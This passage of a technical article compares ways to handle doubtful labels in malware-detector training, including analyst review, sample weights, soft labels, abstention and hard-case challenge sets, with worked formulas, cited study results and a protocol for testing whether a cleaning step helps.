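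Cleaning can also affect how developers read their own test results. HaloGuard's developers reviewed their guard's remaining errors and concluded that most of the harmful prompts it seemed to miss were harmless prompts mislabeled in the benchmarks. That may be true, since Zhu and colleagues found many doubtful labels. But reviewing only the errors can only raise a model's score, because it doesn't correct wrong labels that the model agreed with.

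As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that trains the same guard with and without a particular filter or deduplication, then compares its false alarms on harmless near-misses or its misses on disguised requests. Companies have some reason to keep such details private. Sharma and colleagues write that they left out parts of their method to protect the system. *SafeLens* (2026), which describes a guard for videos, acknowledges that its filter may discard some correctly labelled videos, but says the main aim was to reduce noise overall.

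## Alternatives to deletion, and how to test a cleaning step

Deleting a suspect example is quick, but it throws away a real file or message along with its doubtful label. Here are five other things a team could do with the app that three of 70 antivirus engines flag:

| Option | What the team does with the app | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Asks an analyst for a label | Analysts have time for only a few files |
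| Lower weight | Trains on it as malware, but counts it less than other apps | A wrong label still does some harm |
| Soft label | Trains on it as, say, 50% likely to be malware | Someone has to estimate the percentage |
| Abstention | Lets the detector pass apps like it to a person | Someone has to review them |
| Challenge set | Keeps it out of training and tests on it once its label has settled | The detector learns nothing from it |

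### Sending uncertain apps to analysts

Expert review is the most expensive option per file, so a team has to choose the files well. A noise filter deletes the items a model fits worst. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, did nearly the reverse. Every month they labelled the new apps their detector was least sure about and added them to the training data, to stop the detector from going out of date. The F1 score of a detector trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months.

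Their network turns each app into a point. Training pulls apps of one malware family as close together as possible, keeps malware from different families within a distance m of each other, and pushes malicious and harmless apps at least 2m apart. For a new app, the detector predicts a label, finds the nearest training apps and computes

uncertainty = A + B − λ ln p.

A is the average of max(0, d − m) over the neighbours that have the predicted label, where d is the distance to the neighbour. B is the average of max(0, 2m − d) over the neighbours with the other label. p is the probability the network assigns to its own prediction, and λ balances the two parts. With m = 0.5, an app whose neighbours are all at distance 0.3 and include both labels has A = 0 and B = 0.7. If those neighbours all had the predicted label, A and B would both be 0.

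The researchers trained on apps from 2012 and tested month by month from mid-2013 to 2018, with 200 newly labelled apps a month. Their detector missed 9% of the malware and flagged 0.48% of harmless apps. The best earlier method, a linear classifier that also received labels for the apps it classified with the least certainty, missed 14% and flagged 0.86%. A classifier without updates missed 38%.

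In June 2014, both detectors missed every sample of the Mecor ransomware family, which made up 47% of the missed malware. The new method selected some Mecor apps for labelling that month, and its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. The linear classifier never selected any, apparently because it was too confident that they were harmless, and its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year. Selecting uncertain samples for labelling therefore works only if the uncertainty measure gives evasive samples high scores.

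The study simulated its analysts by using later VirusTotal data to supply each label the method requested, so no analyst was ever wrong or undecided. The second dataset, from 2019 to 2021, excluded disputed apps because it included only malware with more than 15 detections and harmless apps with none. Real analysts would probably do worse on the apps this method sends them. The researchers also warn that attackers could submit clean-label poison designed to be selected.

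Later tests were less favourable to the method. When Liu and colleagues removed test apps that matched training apps, it still led in F1, but by a smaller margin. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) ran an adapted version on apps from mid-2022 to 2024, with 400 new labels a month. Its F1 averaged 39.1%, while the best of the other methods reached 43.5%.

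### Lower weights and soft labels

Training normally minimizes the sum of the losses on all examples. A team that doubts some labels can minimize

Σ w(i) × L(i)

instead, where L(i) is the loss on example i and w(i) is its weight. A weight of 1 keeps the example as it is and a weight of 0 deletes it. A weight in between limits the damage from a wrong label but also reduces the benefit of a right one. If a team sets weights by how far the labellers agree, an evenly split item gets a weight of zero, so this can turn into deletion by another name.

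A soft label changes the target that the detector is trained towards. Suppose a file is 70% likely to be malware. If a team labels it malware with a low weight, training still pushes the detector's probability for it towards 100%, but less strongly. With a soft label of 0.7, training pushes the probability towards 70%.

For several classes, the loss with soft labels is

L = −Σ q(k) ln p(k),

where q(k) is the share of votes for class k and p(k) is the model's probability for it. Muhumuza and colleagues used this kind of training for one of their hate speech models. If two of three people call a post hate speech and the third calls it offensive, q is 0.67 for hate speech, 0.33 for offensive and 0 for normal. Here are the losses for two invented predictions:

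| | Hate speech | Offensive | Normal | Loss against the majority label | Loss against the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Prediction B | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

Training on the majority label favours A, which gives the minority view very little probability, while training on the votes favours B. The lowest possible loss against these votes is 0.64, reached when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares. Muhumuza and colleagues used KL divergence, which subtracts that 0.64 from the loss and trains the model in the same way.

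Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of training on three datasets covering sentence pairs, politeness and ambiguous photographs. Soft labels gave equal or better accuracy on all three and brought the models' probabilities 32% closer, on average, to the annotators' votes. In the hate speech study, soft labels did not make the model more accurate on disputed posts.

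The number of votes may explain part of the difference. If 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% would not, a panel of three is unanimous 28% of the time, and the soft label then shows no disagreement. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) tested a remedy on photographs. At the start of every pass through the data, the method draws one of each item's votes at random and trains on that instead of the vote shares. The expected loss is the same as with soft labels, but the models did better when each item had only a few votes. With many votes per item, the two methods performed equally well.

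Antivirus verdicts need more care because the share of engines that flag a file is not the probability that it is malware. If three of 70 engines flag a file, the share is 4%, but Molina-Coronado and colleagues found that about half of the disputed apps that settled on a later scan turned out to be malicious. A team could estimate soft labels from its own rescans by counting how often files with three detections end up as malware.

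Another approach leaves the main label unchanged and trains the detector to predict the vendors' verdicts as well. *ALOHA* (2019) trained malware detectors this way. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, adding the verdicts as targets cut the share of missed malware by 18%, and using all the extra targets cut it by 43%. These figures cover malware in general, so they don't show how much the extra targets help with disputed files.

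### Letting the detector abstain

A detector that can abstain passes its least certain predictions to a person. Guard models with a "controversial" class offer a similar option. Both approaches can miss well-disguised items.

Herzog and colleagues tested 16 ways of scoring confidence on Android apps. Each month they used the scores from the previous six months to set a threshold meant to hold back 400 apps. They also checked how many of the month's errors were among the 400 least certain apps. Random selection would have found 11.7% of the errors. The 16 scores found between 17% and 31%, so every score missed at least two thirds of them. One score had its highest error rate among its most confident 1% of predictions, where 16.8% were wrong, compared with about 8% for all predictions.

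For nine of the 16 scores, abstaining lowered F1 on the remaining apps. This can happen even when the detector holds back many errors, because it also holds back malware that it had caught. Suppose a detector catches 40 of 100 malicious apps and raises 20 false alarms. It then abstains on 20 of its correct detections, 10 of its false alarms and 5 of its misses:

| | Malware caught | Malware missed | False alarms | F1 |
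|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Apps the detector still decides | 20 | 55 | 10 | 0.38 |
| After people correctly label the 35 others | 45 | 55 | 10 | 0.58 |

Abstaining helps in this example only if someone reviews the apps that were set aside. Herzog and colleagues point out that F1 on the remaining apps does not measure what happens after review.

The effect of abstention also depended on the score used. On the adapted version of Chen, Ding and Wagner's detector, abstaining based on the classifier's probability lowered F1 from 39.1% to 25.8%, while using the neighbour-based score raised it to 43.2%. However, the neighbour-based score found fewer of the errors and held back 16% of the apps for people to review, instead of 10%. Across all the scores, the share held back ranged from 9% to 24% when the target was 11.7%, so a team can't rely on such a threshold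 to keep its workload steady.

### The 58 harmless documents

A team can also collect known hard cases and keep them for testing. The EMBER2024 challenge set does this for malware that no engine caught at first. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (Raff, Filar and Holt, 2020) describes a small set of harmless files that were hard to classify. It contains 58 Microsoft Office documents with macros, which are small embedded programs. Most came from two financial products that many businesses use. Several versions of a commercial detector's model kept flagging such files because their macros were long and behaved much like malicious ones.

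On the ordinary test set, the commercial detector caught 99.65% of the malware while flagging about 0.1% of harmless files. But it wrongly flagged all 58 hard documents. Moving the threshold could not fix this without making the detector call almost every file harmless. A list of approved files did not work either, since an Office document's hash changes whenever someone saves it.

The researchers switched to a neural network that reads the macro code directly, and corrected its last layer each time a user reported a false alarm. That layer has a list of weights w. It multiplies them by the numbers x that the network computes for the file, adds up the results and flags the file if the sum is positive. The correction is the smallest change that puts the file clearly on the right side:

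new w = w + τyx, where τ = (1 − y(w·x)) / ‖x‖²,

and y is 1 for malicious and −1 for harmless. For example, if w is (0.5, 0.5) and a harmless file has x = (1, 2), the sum is 1.5 and the layer flags it. Then τ is 2.5/5 = 0.5, the new weights are (0, −0.5), and the sum for this file becomes −1.

Normally this algorithm caps τ, since one mislabelled file could otherwise ruin the model. The cap works like a lower weight. Raff and colleagues removed it because they wanted each confirmed false alarm to disappear at once. They showed the 58 files to the model one at a time in 200 random orders and counted the errors it made along the way:

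| Detector | Files flagged with no corrections | Average flagged with corrections | Malware caught on the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial detector | 58 | – | 99.65% |
| Neural network, full corrections | 34 | 2.5 | 58.35% |
| Neural network, ordinary small updates | 22 | 15.3 | 66.18% |

The network never needed more than five full corrections, probably because most of the files came from two products, so fixing one file also fixed others like it. But the network was a much weaker detector overall, so Raff and colleagues suggest switching to it only for customers who run into such files. To guard against users who report real malware as harmless, they also estimate how much each correction would damage the model and block the most damaging ones. When they deliberately swapped labels, the estimates closely matched the actual damage.

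After the corrections, the share of malware caught fell from 58% to 28%, but false alarms on the ordinary test also fell, from 0.1% to about 0.001% of harmless files. When the researchers reset the threshold to allow 0.1% again, the model caught 58% of the malware and still passed all 58 documents. A comparison at only the old threshold would have made the corrections seem to halve detection.

### When adding hard data makes things worse

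Keeping hard cases in the training data can have a cost too. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, trained detectors on two collections of Windows programs, then trained them again with a third collection added. The third held about 107,000 files, many of them deliberately obfuscated. The researchers tried 24 detectors with each training set and tested them on other collections. INFERNO contains malware built with attack tools, TRITIUM has malware found in real use in 2022, and SOREL-20M is a much larger and older collection. The table shows the detector with the best F1 in each case:

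| Test collection | F1 without obfuscated files | F1 with them | Malware caught at 0.1% false positives, without | Malware caught at 0.1% false positives, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFERNO | 94.5% | 95.4% | 46% | 86% |
| TRITIUM | 98.2% | 98.6% | 81% | 66% |
| SOREL-20M | 85.5% | 69.7% | 30% | 9% |

On SOREL-20M the loss was large by both measures. Vieira and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the obfuscated files and the other collections. They argue that obfuscation spreads out the files within each class, which narrows the gap between malicious and harmless ones.

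Vieira and colleagues report results after the addition only for a mixed test set, so we can't tell how much the added files helped with obfuscated malware itself. There was plenty of room for improvement, because the main detector had been close to guessing on the obfuscated collection, with a ROC AUC of 0.55. The study also didn't test adding the same number of ordinary files, so some of the loss might come from mixing in any new collection. Still, a team can't assume that more hard data always helps, or that it helps on every kind of file.

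### A test for any cleaning step

Because deleting hard cases and adding them can each help or hurt, a team has to measure the effect on its own data. The three-way comparison for sanitization, with a few additions, works for any cleaning step:

1. Before cleaning anything, set aside test files in separate slices. Easy files are those that the engines agreed on from the start. Disputed files had a few detections at first and got a clear label later, from rescans or an analyst. Evasive files are malware that nothing caught at first. A slice of unusual harmless files, like the 58 documents, is also worth having. None of the labels should come from the filter, or the test will reward the detector for agreeing with it.
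2. Train one detector on the raw data, one on the cleaned data and one on raw data thinned at random. To guard against removal-budget confounding, the thinning should remove as many malicious and as many harmless files as the cleaning did.
3. Set each detector's threshold on separate harmless files, so that all three flag the same share of them.
4. Compare the three on each slice, and repeat the training several times with different random seeds.

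The third step matters because metrics that summarize performance over all thresholds can disagree. On 256 evasive Android apps from the EMBER2024 challenge set, Joyce and colleagues tested a detector trained only on Android apps and one trained on every file type. The Android detector had the higher ROC AUC (0.91 against 0.87) but a far lower PR AUC (0.24 against 0.76). The share of malware caught at the false positive rate the team can tolerate is a more direct measure of practical performance.

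In a hypothetical example, the test set has 100,000 harmless files, and each detector flags 1,000 of them. It also has 10,000 malicious files, of which 9,000 are easy, 700 disputed and 300 evasive.

| | Raw data | Cleaned data | Thinned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy malware caught | 8,460 (94%) | 8,640 (96%) | 8,415 (93.5%) |
| Disputed malware caught | 420 (60%) | 399 (57%) | 413 (59%) |
| Evasive malware caught | 120 (40%) | 75 (25%) | 117 (39%) |
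| All malware caught | 9,000 (90%) | 9,114 (91.1%) | 8,945 (89.5%) |
| Overall accuracy | 98.18% | 98.29% | 98.13% |
| Flagged among 200 unusual harmless files | 60 | 110 | 62 |

Cleaning raised overall accuracy, and the detector caught 114 more malicious files. But the detector also caught 45 fewer evasive ones and flagged nearly twice as many of the unusual harmless files. After random thinning, it caught only three fewer evasive files, so nearly all the damage came from which files the filter deleted.

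Whether the team should accept the cleaned detector depends on how much evasive malware it expects to face. With these rates, and with disputed files staying at 7% of malware, the raw detector would catch more in total once evasive files rose from 3% to about 10% of malware, which could happen quickly if attackers adapt. One compromise would be to keep the filter but send the files it would delete to an analyst.

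The team should also compare the detectors file by file. *Regression aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* studies security regression, in which an updated detector misses malware that the previous version caught, even though its average performance has improved. This affected up to 3–6% of the malware after updates. In the invented example, the cleaned detector might miss 55 evasive files that the raw one catches, and catch 10 that the raw one misses. An analyst could then check whether the 55 resemble the files the filter deleted.

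### How much a small slice can tell

Slices of hard cases are usually small. With 58 files, a single error changes the error rate by 1.7 percentage points. Even a perfect result leaves a lot of room for doubt. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of all files of this kind, the chance that it would pass 58 out of 58 is

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.05,

or about one in twenty. So zero errors on 58 files is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 5%. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, a team would need about 3,000 files without an error. These sums also assume that the files are independent. If most of them come from two products, they tell the team less about other products than 58 unrelated files would.

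In the invented test, the drop from 120 to 75 evasive files out of 300 is too large to be chance, but the drop from 420 to 399 disputed files could easily be. Chance can also affect results at very low false positive rates, because they depend on very few harmless files. INFERNO, a collection in the study of obfuscated malware, has only 1,432 harmless files, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allows just one false alarm. The rise from 46% to 86% on that collection therefore depends on the scores of one or two harmless files.

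When collecting more files is too expensive, a team can make the test harder, so that detectors make more errors and the differences between them are easier to see. Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) designed a method for this in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*. They note that on ordinary malware data, reliably detecting an improvement in a good detector can take more than 30 million files.

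They took 184 malware families with 10,000 files each, trained a simple neural network on each family together with harmless files, and measured how much of every other family each network detected. For each difficulty level, they searched for ten training families and ten different test families such that every training family gave about the same detection rate on every test family. The target rate was 90% for the easy tests, 50% for the medium and 25% for the hard. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, was 99.64% accurate on ordinary data, 99.08% on the easy tests, 90.80% on the medium and 72.80% on the hard.

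XGBoost would make about 144 errors on 40,000 test files at 99.64% accuracy, and almost 10,900 at 72.80%. If a cleaning step removed a tenth of those errors, the difference would be about 14 files in the first case, which could be luck, and about 1,090 in the second, which would be obvious.

Simpler ways of building a hard test did not work, because a test that every detector fails can't show which one is better. When Patel and colleagues trained on the ten families that helped the network least in detecting other malware, it caught nearly everything in those ten and almost nothing else.

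These tests cover only large families that the detector has never seen, so a team still needs to test on its own disputed and evasive files. But one of the precautions is useful for any hard test. Patel and colleagues chose the families with a weaker model that used different features from XGBoost, because a test built from XGBoost's own errors could have been unfairly hard on it. A team testing a noise filter should likewise not use the filter's scores to choose its hard slice, because many of the highest-scoring files have wrong labels, and a detector that classified them correctly would lose points.
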